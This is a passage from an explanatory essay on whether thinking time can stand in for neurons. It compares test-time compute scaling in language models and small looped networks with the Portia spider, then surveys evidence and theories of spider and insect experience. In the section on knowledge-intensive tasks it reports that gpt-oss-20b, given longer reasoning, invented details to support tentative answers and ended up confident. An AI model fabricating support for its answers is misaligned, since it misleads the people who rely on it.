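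Longer chains of thought and internal loops most closely match the hypothesis that time can stand in for neurons, but separate attempts at a problem could also save hardware. A single machine could make them one after another and would need little memory beyond a tally of the answers.

How much repeated attempts help depends on how often the model solves the problem in a single attempt. If it succeeds 10% of the time, ten independent attempts include at least one correct answer 65% of the time, and thirty attempts 96% of the time. If it never succeeds, more attempts don't help. A checker that recognises correct answers can pick one out from the attempts. Without a checker, researchers have to take the most common answer, which is correct only if no wrong answer comes up more often.

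Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, compared the serial and parallel methods on 500 maths problems, using a model with 32 billion parameters. They either made the model write one chain of thought of between 1,024 and 8,192 tokens, or took a vote among several shorter ones. One long chain needed fewer tokens in total to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because the attempts ran side by side.

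### Exchange rates

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made an early measurement of the trade-off between computation used in training and computation used to choose moves. He studied Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself and combines a neural network that judges positions with a search through possible future moves. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved copies at many points during training and, for the largest board, 9 × 9, varied the number of positions a copy searched before each move from 1 to 512.

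For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. At that rate, a program that looked at only one position per move would need about 200 times as much training to match one that searched 512. Jones was surprised that one kind of compute could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search during play only has to find a good move for the position on the board, whereas training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Something similar may hold for a *Portia* on a tower, which has to solve only the scene in front of it, while a brain that knew the right route at a glance would have to be ready for every possible scene.

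However, Jones's extra training compute went partly into larger networks and partly into longer training, so his figure does not show how thinking time trades off against network size alone. Each program's gains from searching further also levelled off. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work on Connect Four and Pentago in which playing strength rose predictably with training compute and network size, but that work did not measure how either trades off against search.

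Language models allow a more direct comparison of size and time. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared a small model given extra inference-time compute with a model 14 times larger, using the same total number of arithmetic operations for both. The small model could outperform the large one on problems it already solved some of the time, as would be expected from repeated attempts. The best way to use the extra compute also depended on the difficulty of the question. Matching the method to the difficulty made the compute more than four times as efficient as picking the best of many attempts.

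The philosopher Toby Ord made another estimate from two charts that OpenAI published of its model o1's scores on a school maths competition. Using 100 times more inference-time compute raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Because the score rose about half as much with the same increase in training, Ord calculated that matching 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

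Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives three reasons for caution about this estimate. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts have few points, and newer training methods may have a much steeper curve. If Ord is right, ten times more reinforcement learning is worth only about as much as three times more inference, compared with fifteen times in Hex. This ratio evidently depends on the task and the kind of training, so neither figure can be used to estimate how many minutes of looking would replace a given number of a spider's neurons.

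### Cheap models with long chains of thought

Current language models often have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering. A small model on a high setting can sometimes match a more expensive one on a low setting. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about new models, gave an example in 2026 from Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index. DeepSeek V4 Flash at maximum effort scored 50 on the index at a cost of about $0.028 per task, ranking ahead of MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters. Models with similar or lower scores, including Kimi K3 at low effort, cost about ten times as much.

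Price is an imperfect measure of size, and companies train their models differently, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of time. Training also changes how much time a model needs. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini wrote about 43 million tokens at high effort in April 2025 to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score at low effort with 5 million tokens. Its tokens cost more each, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year, partly because companies train smaller models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones.

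Epoch AI thinks there is probably a number of parameters below which a model is too small to have strong general abilities, however it is trained. If so, a longer chain of thought can make up for having fewer parameters only above that size.

Rising compute per task is also weak evidence that models are replacing size with time, because the tasks may be getting larger. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates taking on larger tasks from spending more compute on the same task. A person takes longer to write a book than a letter, but the extra time does not make up for a smaller brain. Similarly, a *Portia* that waits longer in front of a complicated scene is not necessarily using time to make up for having few neurons.

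### Networks that solve larger mazes when they run longer

Language models have billions of parameters and are trained on an enormous amount of text, so small networks with internal loops are a better comparison for a spider. Researchers have often tested these small networks on mazes.

*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021) introduced a set of 180,000 mazes, divided equally among grids of 9 × 9, 11 × 11 and 13 × 13. The network receives a picture with a green square at the start and a red square at the end, and has to mark the shortest path between them. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

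Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on small mazes with 20 passes through the loop, then tested them on large ones. The networks solved about half of the large mazes with 20 passes, and the same networks, unchanged, solved more than 70% with 25. Feedforward networks of the same depth did worse on the large mazes.

This clearly shows that extra time alone can extend what a network does, and following a rod by eye is a similar task. However, the networks had 512 channels in their internal layers, so they kept hundreds of numbers for each place in the maze. They also processed the whole maze at every pass, whereas *Portia* sees only a small part of its route in detail at any moment.

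### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters. It has two four-layer networks, a fast one that works on details and a slow one that updates the overall plan. In each step, the fast network runs twice and the slow one runs once, and then this sequence repeats once. The model takes up to 16 steps, each starting from the internal state that the last one left. Over 16 steps, the computation is 384 layers deep.

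Sapient tested HRM on difficult Sudokus, mazes, and a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In each ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. HRM learned from only about 1,000 examples of each kind of task. The company explained the result by comparing HRM's two networks with the brain, where different processes run at different speeds.

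*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) tested that explanation. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a competition on the puzzles, gave HRM tasks that were not public. It scored 32% on the first version of the test, ARC-AGI-1, compared with 41% on the public tasks, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When the researchers replaced HRM's two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of the same size, put through the same loop, the score was within about 5 points of HRM's, so the design mattered little. The number of steps had a large effect, with two steps in training instead of one adding 13 points and eight doubling the score.

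But most of that benefit came from looping during training. A model trained with up to 16 steps but limited to one when answering scored more than 15 points higher than a model trained with one step. Further steps while answering helped less. Looping had mostly helped the network learn better weights, which it could then use in a single pass. The time-for-neurons hypothesis instead requires that a finished brain do better when it runs for longer.

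### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It is one network of two layers, with 5 to 7 million parameters, and it keeps a draft answer and a scratchpad of intermediate results. One step of the model works as follows:

1. The network updates the scratchpad six times. Each time, it reads the puzzle, the draft and the scratchpad itself.
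2. The network reads the draft and the scratchpad and writes a new draft.
3. It carries out both operations twice more, so the network runs 21 times in all.

In testing, the model takes 16 steps, which run the same two layers 336 times, equivalent to 672 layers. During training, the program compares the draft with the correct answer after every step and adjusts the weights, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it receives. It also learns to estimate whether the draft is already correct, so training can move on to another puzzle early.

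For Sudoku, Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the network on 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 shuffled versions, and tested it on about 423,000 others. The Sudoku experiment generally took less than 36 hours on one graphics processor. For mazes, she used 1,000 grids of 30 × 30 squares, each with a shortest path longer than 110 squares. The paper won first place among papers in ARC Prize's 2025 competition.

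The table compares these networks with the Simpler Tiny Recursive Model (STRM), which Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) describe in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. STRM keeps one internal state instead of two. Some parts of that state change quickly and serve as working memory, while others change slowly and hold the answer.

| Network | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
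|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, no loop | 27 million | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | 5–7 million | 92.1% | 94.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The improvement on mazes is partly an artefact. Several paths through a maze can be equally short, but the test accepts only one. Glass and colleagues found that TRM's training program rotated and flipped mazes in a way that made the network tend to choose the wrong one. When they corrected this, TRM scored 94.5%, about the same as STRM.

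The loop matters, since a network with 27 million parameters and no loop solved none of the Sudokus. Jolicoeur-Martineau also compared size with time directly. A network with four layers and three scratchpad updates per round solved 79.5% of the Sudokus, while one with two layers and six updates solved 87.4%, using half as many parameters and about the same amount of computation.

The small network may do better because data were scarce, which is a simpler explanation than thinking time standing in for neurons. With only 1,000 puzzles to learn from, a larger network can memorise them instead of learning how to solve them. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that this explains the result, though she says she has no theory to back it up. If she is right, more data might remove the small network's advantage. Glass and colleagues mention another looped model that scores 16.0% on ARC-AGI-2 with twice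 as many layers, though it also trained for twice as long.

*Less is More* also compares TRM with much larger language models. DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, solved none of the Sudokus and scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1. But TRM was trained only on these puzzles, while R1 was not trained on them. Grok-4 scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, far above any small network in the table, and newer language models have scored much higher.

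### Running a finished network for longer

The best test of the hypothesis is to leave a trained network alone and change only how long it runs. Glass and colleagues did this with STRM on Sudoku, having trained it with up to 16 steps:

| Steps allowed | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
| 32 | 94.8% |
| 64 | 96.7% |

Each doubling of thinking time removed roughly 40% of the remaining failures. The gains shrank but continued well beyond the number of steps the network took in training.

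In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of 16. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for one version of the network and from 74.4% to 91.9% for another. The first version had 408 puzzles unsolved after 16 steps and later solved 283 of them, half of these within 62 steps.

The failures at 16 steps were therefore mostly unfinished calculations. Krishna and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if the network produced the right answer at any step, which could overstate the success of a network that found the answer and then lost it. But the first version never lost the solution to 859 of the 875 puzzles it solved, and it had recovered the other 16 solutions by the end. Its internal state also changed much less after it found the answer.

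On the remaining 125 puzzles, the internal state kept changing for all 512 steps without reaching a solution. These puzzles were not rated as harder than the rest. More time alone might never solve them, but a different starting point or a random disturbance might. Glass and colleagues list several attempts of this kind. One, which adds noise to many parallel runs and selects among them, solved 98.75% of the Sudokus. Dillon's *Speed is Confidence* (2026) uses the network's signal to stop. By Glass and colleagues' account, it reached 97% by running several networks and taking the answer of whichever stopped first. Ren and Liu's *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) combined several methods to raise HRM from 54.5% to 96.9%. The most accurate systems therefore tend to combine serial and parallel work.

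Running a network with extra loops can also make up for training it with fewer. *Recursive Scaling in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) tested networks that fill in a Sudoku over several rounds and can loop within each round. With five rounds, a network trained and run with two loops solved 83.2% of the puzzles. The same network solved 91.6% when run with three loops, nearly as many as a network trained with three, which solved 92.4%.

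### Puzzles that more looping barely helps

Results on ARC-AGI are quite different. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version of TRM that ARC Prize had used to check TRM's scores. It solved 38.25% of the puzzles after one pass through the loop and 40.5% after all its passes. Running it for more passes than it had taken in training did not improve its score.

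Parallel work helped much more than repeated looping. The standard procedure gives the network 1,000 copies of each puzzle, with the colours changed or the grid turned, and takes a vote. The network solved 29.25% of the puzzles with a single copy and 40.0% with the vote, a gain of 10.75 percentage points, while repeated looping added about 2.

The network receives a label with each puzzle. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the correct label with a blank or random one, the network solved no puzzles. HRM depends on labels in the same way. Both networks learn a puzzle's rule during training, from its example grids paired with its label, rather than working it out while answering. The label then determines which rule they apply. Because the run included training, ARC Prize spent more than nine hours and $148.50 running HRM on 100 puzzles.

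These networks are therefore narrower than *Portia*. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes, while *Portia* chose the right rod on an unfamiliar apparatus without practice.

### Facts that more thinking cannot supply

Extra thinking time should not help a model that lacks the knowledge a question requires. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested this with 14 language models and three sets of factual questions. The models could not look anything up, and the researchers told most of them to answer only when they were sure. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed.

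Longer reasoning also often led the models to give more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on one set of questions rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. On the same set, 95% of gpt-oss-20b's new mistakes were on questions it had declined to answer at lower reasoning effort. Its chains of thought show how this can happen. It would suggest an answer tentatively, invent details that supported it, and end up confident.

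Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. A model that only thinks for longer is processing what it already contains, which cannot create information about a fact unconnected to anything it knows, such as a stranger's birthday. A little reasoning can still help a model recall what it knows. On questions that required several facts, GPT-5 improved by 3 to 5 points from low to medium effort, then stopped improving although its reasoning more than doubled in length. Gemini 2.5 gained more than 6 points on one set when its token limit rose from 256 to 1,024, because the lower limit had often cut off its reasoning.

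*Portia* can collect new information while it stands on the tower, so this limit applies to it only once it has climbed down.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for problems on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In the simplest, they described two things, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two, but between the description and the question they inserted up to five irrelevant pieces of computer code or statements about probabilities.

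With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% with the irrelevant statements and to about 80% with the code. Its written reasoning moved from the irrelevant details to the simple answer, and then back to the details.

Gema and colleagues asked the model for a set amount of reasoning in one experiment, and in another they let it answer each question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. In the second experiment, DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with five irrelevant statements fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, but the researchers did not see this drop in the first. The second experiment is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model that is already confused may write more. The same problem affects the link Nelson found between longer surveys and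 safer routes.

Longer reasoning did not always do harm. OpenAI's o3 became more accurate with it on the questions with code, and models kept their high accuracy on ordinary arithmetic tests. On another task, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on plausible but irrelevant features, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

A longer look could similarly lead a spider to choose worse if it gave irrelevant parts of the scene more chances to attract attention. *Marpissa*'s long inspections did not help it choose well. But nobody has shown that a *Portia* chooses worse after a longer look, and its narrow field of view may keep some distractions out of sight.

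### How far the comparison with a spider holds

Language models use long reasoning well only after training at enormous scale. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely because it lets a model use longer outputs productively. *Portia*'s skill with detours seems to be innate, so if extra time helps the spider, evolution must have supplied the procedure for using it, much as training does for a model.

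The small looping networks learned such a procedure without billions of parameters. They trained on about 1,000 puzzles, though with many altered copies and hundreds of thousands of corrections in some cases. But each learned only one narrow kind of task. *Portia*'s problem is also fairly narrow, but any procedure it inherits for unfamiliar routes would have to be more general, like the one the maze networks learned, which works on larger problems when it runs for longer.

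A bigger obstacle to the comparison is that "small" means different things in a network and a brain. TRM has few parameters, which are more like connections between neurons than like neurons, but its working memory is not small. Krishna and colleagues give the size of the internal state that TRM carries from step to step on a Sudoku as 2 × 97 × 512, or 99,328 numbers. Anatomists have counted about that many neurons in the whole central nervous system of the large spider *Cupiennius*, so a spider of that size would need all of them to hold the state if each neuron held one number.

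A computer can also save parameters by applying the same stored weights to every square of a grid at once. A brain would need a separate copy of the circuit for each square, or it could use one circuit on each square in turn, which is roughly what *Portia* does when it moves its narrow retina over a scene. The spider would then work serially through places as well as steps, and would take correspondingly longer. But a route with a dozen stretches of rod has fewer parts than a Sudoku with 81 squares, so planning it could require much less state.

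Nervous systems are also noisier than computers, so errors could accumulate, but a looping network that settles on an answer can correct some of its own errors, and a brain might do so too. Krishna and colleagues disturbed the internal state of networks that had already found the answer. In one version of TRM, even the disturbance that initially grew fastest died away within 16 steps. In the other version, it lasted longer.

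An experimenter could compare *Portia* with these networks by hiding the scene from the spider after a random interval. If the spider's brain worked like STRM, its mistakes would become steadily rarer with each doubling of the interval, with no sudden point at which it understood the scene. A few spiders would still fail however long they looked. If two minutes were as good as twenty, the spider would resemble TRM on ARC-AGI, which had nearly finished after its first pass.

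## Arguments about experience spread over time

Hiding the scene from *Portia* after a random interval would show whether extra looking time improves its choices, but not whether the spider experiences the scene. A small system that works in sequence might have no experience. If it has some, it is still unclear whether more time could add to that experience what more neurons would. A spider's experience could be as simple after an hour on the tower as after a minute, even if the hour led to a better choice.

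The evidence that spiders experience anything is thin, and most of it comes from studies of sleep and injury.

### Sleep and injury

People who wake from rapid eye movement (REM) sleep often report vivid dreams, so signs of this stage in another animal raise the question of whether it dreams. Rößler, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Regularly occurring bouts of retinal movements suggest an REM sleep–like state*, looked for them in *Evarcha arcuata*, a jumping spider that spends the night hanging upside down from a silk line. They filmed 34 newly emerged spiderlings, whose bodies are transparent enough to show the retinas. The retinas moved in bouts of about 77 seconds, roughly every 17 minutes. The spiders curled their legs during 135 of 342 bouts and never outside one. Their retinas stayed still when they stretched or cleaned themselves and were presumably awake.

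A twitching animal need not be asleep. According to ScienceBlog's *Australian jumping spiders twitch through REM-like sleep*, a commentary on the 2022 paper pointed out that nobody had run the usual tests for sleep. Geiger, Capelle and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral evidence for two-stage sleep in spiders*, ran them on *Portia fimbriata*. One test was to play a tone that grew louder over ten seconds and time the spider's reaction. They tested each spider once:

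| State when the tone began | Spiders that reacted | Average delay among those that did |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 10 of 10 | 1.7 seconds |
| Still for at least 15 minutes | 10 of 10 | 2.7 seconds |
| REM-like bout | 6 of 10 | 4.3 seconds |

Geiger and colleagues also disturbed 13 spiders for a night by putting 25 live fruit flies in with each. Over the next day and night, the spiders spent 16.9 minutes in the REM-like state, compared with 9.4 minutes before. Animals typically make up for lost sleep in this way.

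This is good evidence that *Portia* sleeps, but not that it dreams. The researchers had only video, with no brain recordings. Rößler and colleagues leave open whether the spiders have visual dreams, and suggest repeatedly showing them the same moving pattern by day to see whether the retinal movements it causes return at night. Even if they did, the spider might be replaying the movements without experiencing anything. *Looking back*, a review of sleep across the animal kingdom, mentions a proposal that the twitches of REM sleep help animals develop and maintain control of their bodies, which would not require dreams.

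The evidence on pain is also indirect. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, lists six kinds of behaviour that simple reflexes do not explain well, such as rubbing a wound or putting up with a harmful stimulus to get a large enough reward. He finds evidence for all six in crustaceans and insects but for only two in spiders, which learn to avoid sources of harm and sometimes shed an injured leg. The jumping spider *Hasarius adansoni*, for example, learned to avoid visual signals that came with heat or electric shocks.

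In one experiment on leg-shedding, researchers injected components of bee venom into spiders' legs one at a time. Four of the nine components made spiders shed the leg, and all four cause pain in humans. Two of the five that did not also cause pain in humans. By chance alone, all four effective components would be among the six painful ones about 12% of the time, so the pattern is only suggestive. Elwood himself points out that evidence consistent with pain does not prove it, and that leg-shedding might be a reflex in crustaceans.

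He reports no experiment in which spiders had to weigh harm against reward. An experimenter could run one with the water apparatus that Cross and Jackson used for detours, by warming the walkway slightly and seeing whether hungrier spiders were more willing to cross it. If they were, that would show that the spiders weigh harm against reward, which a reflex does not do, though they could do so without feeling anything.

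### From insects to spiders

Researchers have debated experience in insects for longer than in spiders. In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Barron and Klein proposed that insects are capable of subjective experience. They argue that structures in the vertebrate midbrain combine signals from the senses and the body into a simulation of the moving animal in space, and that this is enough for the most basic kind of experience. In their view, structures in the insect brain do the same job.

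On this view, whether an animal has experience depends on what its brain models, not how many cells it has. Spiders may meet this condition too. *Phidippus* turned to face a missing fly at an angle that allowed for the distance it had walked, so it must keep track of its own position in some form. Spiders also have a structure in the middle of the brain, the arcuate body, that anatomists often compare with the insect brain structure Barron and Klein's argument relies on.

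Adamo (2016), in *Subjective experience in insects*, objects that this definition of experience is so broad that some modern robots might meet it. She also argues that the extra neurons needed for experience would burden an insect proportionately more than a mammal, which could weaken natural selection for it. This second objection depends on experience requiring extra neurons. If an animal could have it by using its existing neurons for longer, it would need more time instead, and small brains would be at less of a disadvantage.

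The biologists and philosophers who signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness in 2024 see "at least a realistic possibility" of experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, "including, at minimum", octopuses and their relatives, crabs and their relatives, and insects, according to Quanta Magazine's *Insects and Other Animals Have Consciousness, Experts Declare* (2024). They do not name spiders, but the wording leaves room for them. A critic writing in The Transmitter called the declaration a broad overstatement that could hurt research. A realistic possibility is a weak claim, though, and much of the disagreement is about whether announcing it is useful.

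Researchers who take insect experience seriously also acknowledge that little can be established about it. Chittka, Skeels and colleagues (2025), in *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, review work on emotion, prediction, attention and active sleep, and write that there can still be no formal certainty about insect consciousness. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, holds that no available empirical method can determine whether insects are conscious.

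### Why planning does not settle it

*Portia*'s detours are the behaviour most likely to suggest a mind at work. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* describes the usual reply, that insects may be "natural zombies", clever animals without experience. Supporters of this view say that we could build a robot to do the same clever things and would not think it was conscious. Looped networks with a few million parameters can already find the shortest path through a maze, and few people believe that they experience the maze.

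Human vision can also guide action without reported experience. Some people with damage to the brain's main visual area can point to objects in a part of their view where they say they see nothing, a condition known as blindsight. But they usually have to be told to guess, and they rarely use this information to plan something for themselves. This suggests that planning may be better evidence of experience than pointing or dodging, at least in humans.

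The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way to use such differences in animals. Researchers would identify abilities that conscious perception makes possible or easier in people, then test whether an animal loses them under conditions that make a stimulus unconscious for people. With *Portia*, an experimenter could show the lure briefly and then cover it with a confusing pattern. If the spider still turned towards the lure but could no longer choose a route to it, that would resemble the human difference between reacting and planning. This would be the best behavioural evidence so far, but would rest on the assumption that the same abilities depend on experience in spiders and people.

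*Phenomenal interface theory*, a 2025 paper, argues that even if lists of behaviours convinced us that insects have experience, we would still want to know how and why they have it. To judge whether time can replace neurons in producing experience, we need some account of how brains produce it, and the leading accounts disagree.

### A workspace needs readers

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed a version for the brain. In this theory, many specialised processes run at the same time without experience. Something becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that holds very little at a time and makes its contents available to all of these processes, such as those for memory, movement, evaluation and speech. When people have to make two quick decisions in close succession, their second answer is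 delayed. Dehaene thinks this is because the second decision has to wait for the workspace.

This theory best suits a slow, small brain because it describes even human consciousness as serial. *Portia* also partly fits the theory, since the spider takes in detail serially and everything else in parallel.

But a workspace also needs many different systems to use its contents, and a spider cannot reuse one circuit for jobs as different as recognising danger and steering its legs. If *Portia* had only a few such systems, extra time would not give it more.

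Global workspace theory is unclear about whether the systems that use the workspace could take turns. If an item stayed there for ten seconds while one system after another used it, each would have access to it, but never all at once. Dehaene's experiments on people link conscious perception to a sudden surge of activity across much of the brain, about a third of a second after a picture appears. If consciousness requires this surge, taking turns would not be enough. But if the surge is only how a large brain happens to spread information, a small brain might do the same job more slowly.

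### Feedback takes time, but not much

When someone sees a picture, signals first sweep from the eyes through one visual area after another. According to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, this sweep is unconscious, and experience begins when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Experimenters can interfere with this feedback by replacing the picture with a pattern within a few hundredths of a second. The viewer then often reports having seen only the pattern, even though the first sweep has already registered the picture.

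On this theory, experience takes time, but only a fraction of a second. Nothing in the theory suggests that, once the signals have settled, a minute of feedback produces a richer experience than half a second. It is unknown whether *Portia*'s visual centres have this kind of feedback.

*Portia* has a slower loop, in which what it sees affects where it turns its retinas, and so what it sees next. This loop runs through muscles and the outside world, and each pass replaces one view with another. In Lamme's theory, by contrast, feedback returns to cells that are still representing the first view and changes how they represent it. A spider that looked for an hour could complete hundreds of the slow loops without any of the feedback that the theory requires.

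### Experience as a physical structure

Integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi originated, starts from the physical system rather than the tasks it performs. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), an experience is identical to the full structure of causes and effects within a certain set of physical units. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024) adds that this set must have more integrated information than any set it overlaps with. Roughly, integrated information measures how much the units affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do as separate parts. If signals pass only one way between two halves of a system, the whole system has zero integrated information.

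The four-neuron counter for bees is a simple example. None of its cells sends signals back to an earlier one, and the only feedback comes from two cells that excite themselves. On this theory the counter as a whole has no experience, although it reuses its cells for each shape. At most, each of the two self-exciting cells would qualify as a minimal system of its own.

In the popular picture of *Portia*, the spider emulates a larger brain a few percent at a time. The theory implies that even if *Portia* could do this, it would have a spider's experience, if any, and not the larger brain's. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, who include Tononi, made the same point about computers in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024). They compared a system of four units with a simple computer that simulated it exactly. By their analysis, the computer did not have the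 causal structure of the four units. Its parts formed small separate fragments that stayed the same whatever program it ran.

On this theory, a longer process also doesn't produce a larger experience. *Why does time feel the way it does?* explains the feeling of time passing by the structure of a set of units in its current state, not by a process that unfolds over time. An hour of looking would be a long series of experiences, each limited by what the spider's nervous system was like at that moment.

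### The unfolding argument

A recurrent network can be unrolled into a larger one-way network that gives the same answers. Integrated information theory therefore has the awkward implication that a recurrent network of 100 units may have some experience while an equivalent one-way network of 2,000 units has none. The popular hypothesis, by contrast, treats the small, slow system as an inferior version of the large one.

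Doerig, Schurger and colleagues turned this into an objection in *The unfolding argument* (2019). Scientists learn about other people's experience from what they say and do. Any recurrent system has a one-way equivalent that says and does the same things. If we believe both systems' reports, the theory is wrong about the one-way system. If we don't, no report can count against the theory, so it cannot be tested. The same argument applies to recurrent processing theory, and to any other theory that ties experience to a particular causal structure regardless of what the system does. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes this as a deep logical problem, because the physical process that supposedly generates experience need not accompany any particular behaviour.

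Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that a science of consciousness does not have to be limited to outward behaviour. *Only what exists can cause* similarly argues that we should test the theory on the one case we are sure of, our own experience and our own brain, and extend it to other systems if it succeeds. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Adrien Doerig answered that first-person experience cannot rescue such theories. A researcher's own experience reaches other scientists only as a report, and the researcher's one-way equivalent would write the same report.

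*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) extends the problem beyond theories of causal structure. It argues that a theory's predictions can clash with what experimenters infer from behaviour whenever the two can vary independently, and that the theory is untestable if they cannot. On this view, the problem lies partly in how researchers test theories of consciousness in general. The dispute continues, and *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) cites the original argument and replies from both sides.

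The one-way twin would also be much harder to build than it sounds. A nervous system of 100,000 neurons that updates every 10 milliseconds takes 8.64 million steps a day. Unrolling one day of its activity would require 864 billion neurons, about ten times as many as a human brain has. This does not refute Doerig's argument, which requires only that the twin be possible in principle, but no animal will ever be such a twin. If *Portia*'s brain proved to be full of loops, that would be evidence that the spider has experiences only if we already had reason to accept one of these theories.

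### A serial machine on parallel hardware

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave sequence a central role in his account of human consciousness. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he describes the brain as a huge collection of parallel processes. He calls the stream of thought we seem to have, one thing after another, a "virtual machine", like a program that makes one kind of computer behave as another. It runs inefficiently because the brain evolved for other work. Dennett thought that people acquire it largely through culture and the habit of talking to themselves.

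Watts describes a serial brain imitating a parallel one, the reverse of Dennett's account. If Dennett is right, working in sequence does not by itself bring an animal closer to human consciousness, because in people the sequence comes on top of language and an enormous amount of parallel work, and the spider has neither.

But another part of Dennett's account makes the spider's slowness less of an obstacle. He denies that everything comes together and becomes conscious at one place in the brain or at one exact moment. He argues that the brain keeps revising several partial accounts of what is happening, and that there may be no fact about exactly when one of them became an experience. On that view, we should not expect an instant at which *Portia* finishes assembling its scene and starts to see it, because humans have no such instant either.

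### One scene, many looks

Human vision poses a milder form of the same problem. We also see only a small part of a scene sharply at a time, yet we seem to see a whole room.

Experiments on change blindness are evidence against the idea that the brain combines successive views into a detailed picture. If part of a photograph changes during an eye movement or a brief blank, people often miss it, even when it is as large as an aircraft engine disappearing. People seem to carry only a few objects and a rough layout from one look to the next. The psychologist Kevin O'Regan concluded that the world serves as an outside memory, and that we feel we see the whole room because we can look at any part of it whenever we like.

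The philosopher Ned Block thinks we experience more than we can report. He relies partly on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling, who showed people twelve letters in three rows for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four. But if a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to name, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. Most of the letters must therefore have been available for a moment. Critics reply that available information need not be experienced. Either way, the extra letters were gone within about a second, so they could not help join views minutes apart.

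Human experience of a scene seems to depend on a blurred view of the whole, a sharp patch that moves over it, and a little memory from one look to the next. *Portia* has a similar arrangement, although its sharp patch moves far more slowly. If it experiences anything on the tower, it more likely experiences a dim whole with one clear piece than a picture that takes an hour to fill in, because its secondary eyes see the whole scene all the time.

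People hear several notes of a tune together, but not the first and last movements of a symphony. What we experience as the present lasts a few seconds at most. Even one slow rotation of a jumping spider's retina takes longer than that, so its detailed views of two neighbouring objects might not fall within a span like ours.

A long gap does not by itself rule out a single experience. Suppose a computer simulated a human brain at a thousandth of its normal speed, and the simulation had experience. The simulated person would notice nothing odd, because their thoughts would have slowed down as much as everything else in the simulation. A moment they experienced as three seconds long would take 50 minutes by our clocks. What matters in this case is how much each state depends on the ones before it.

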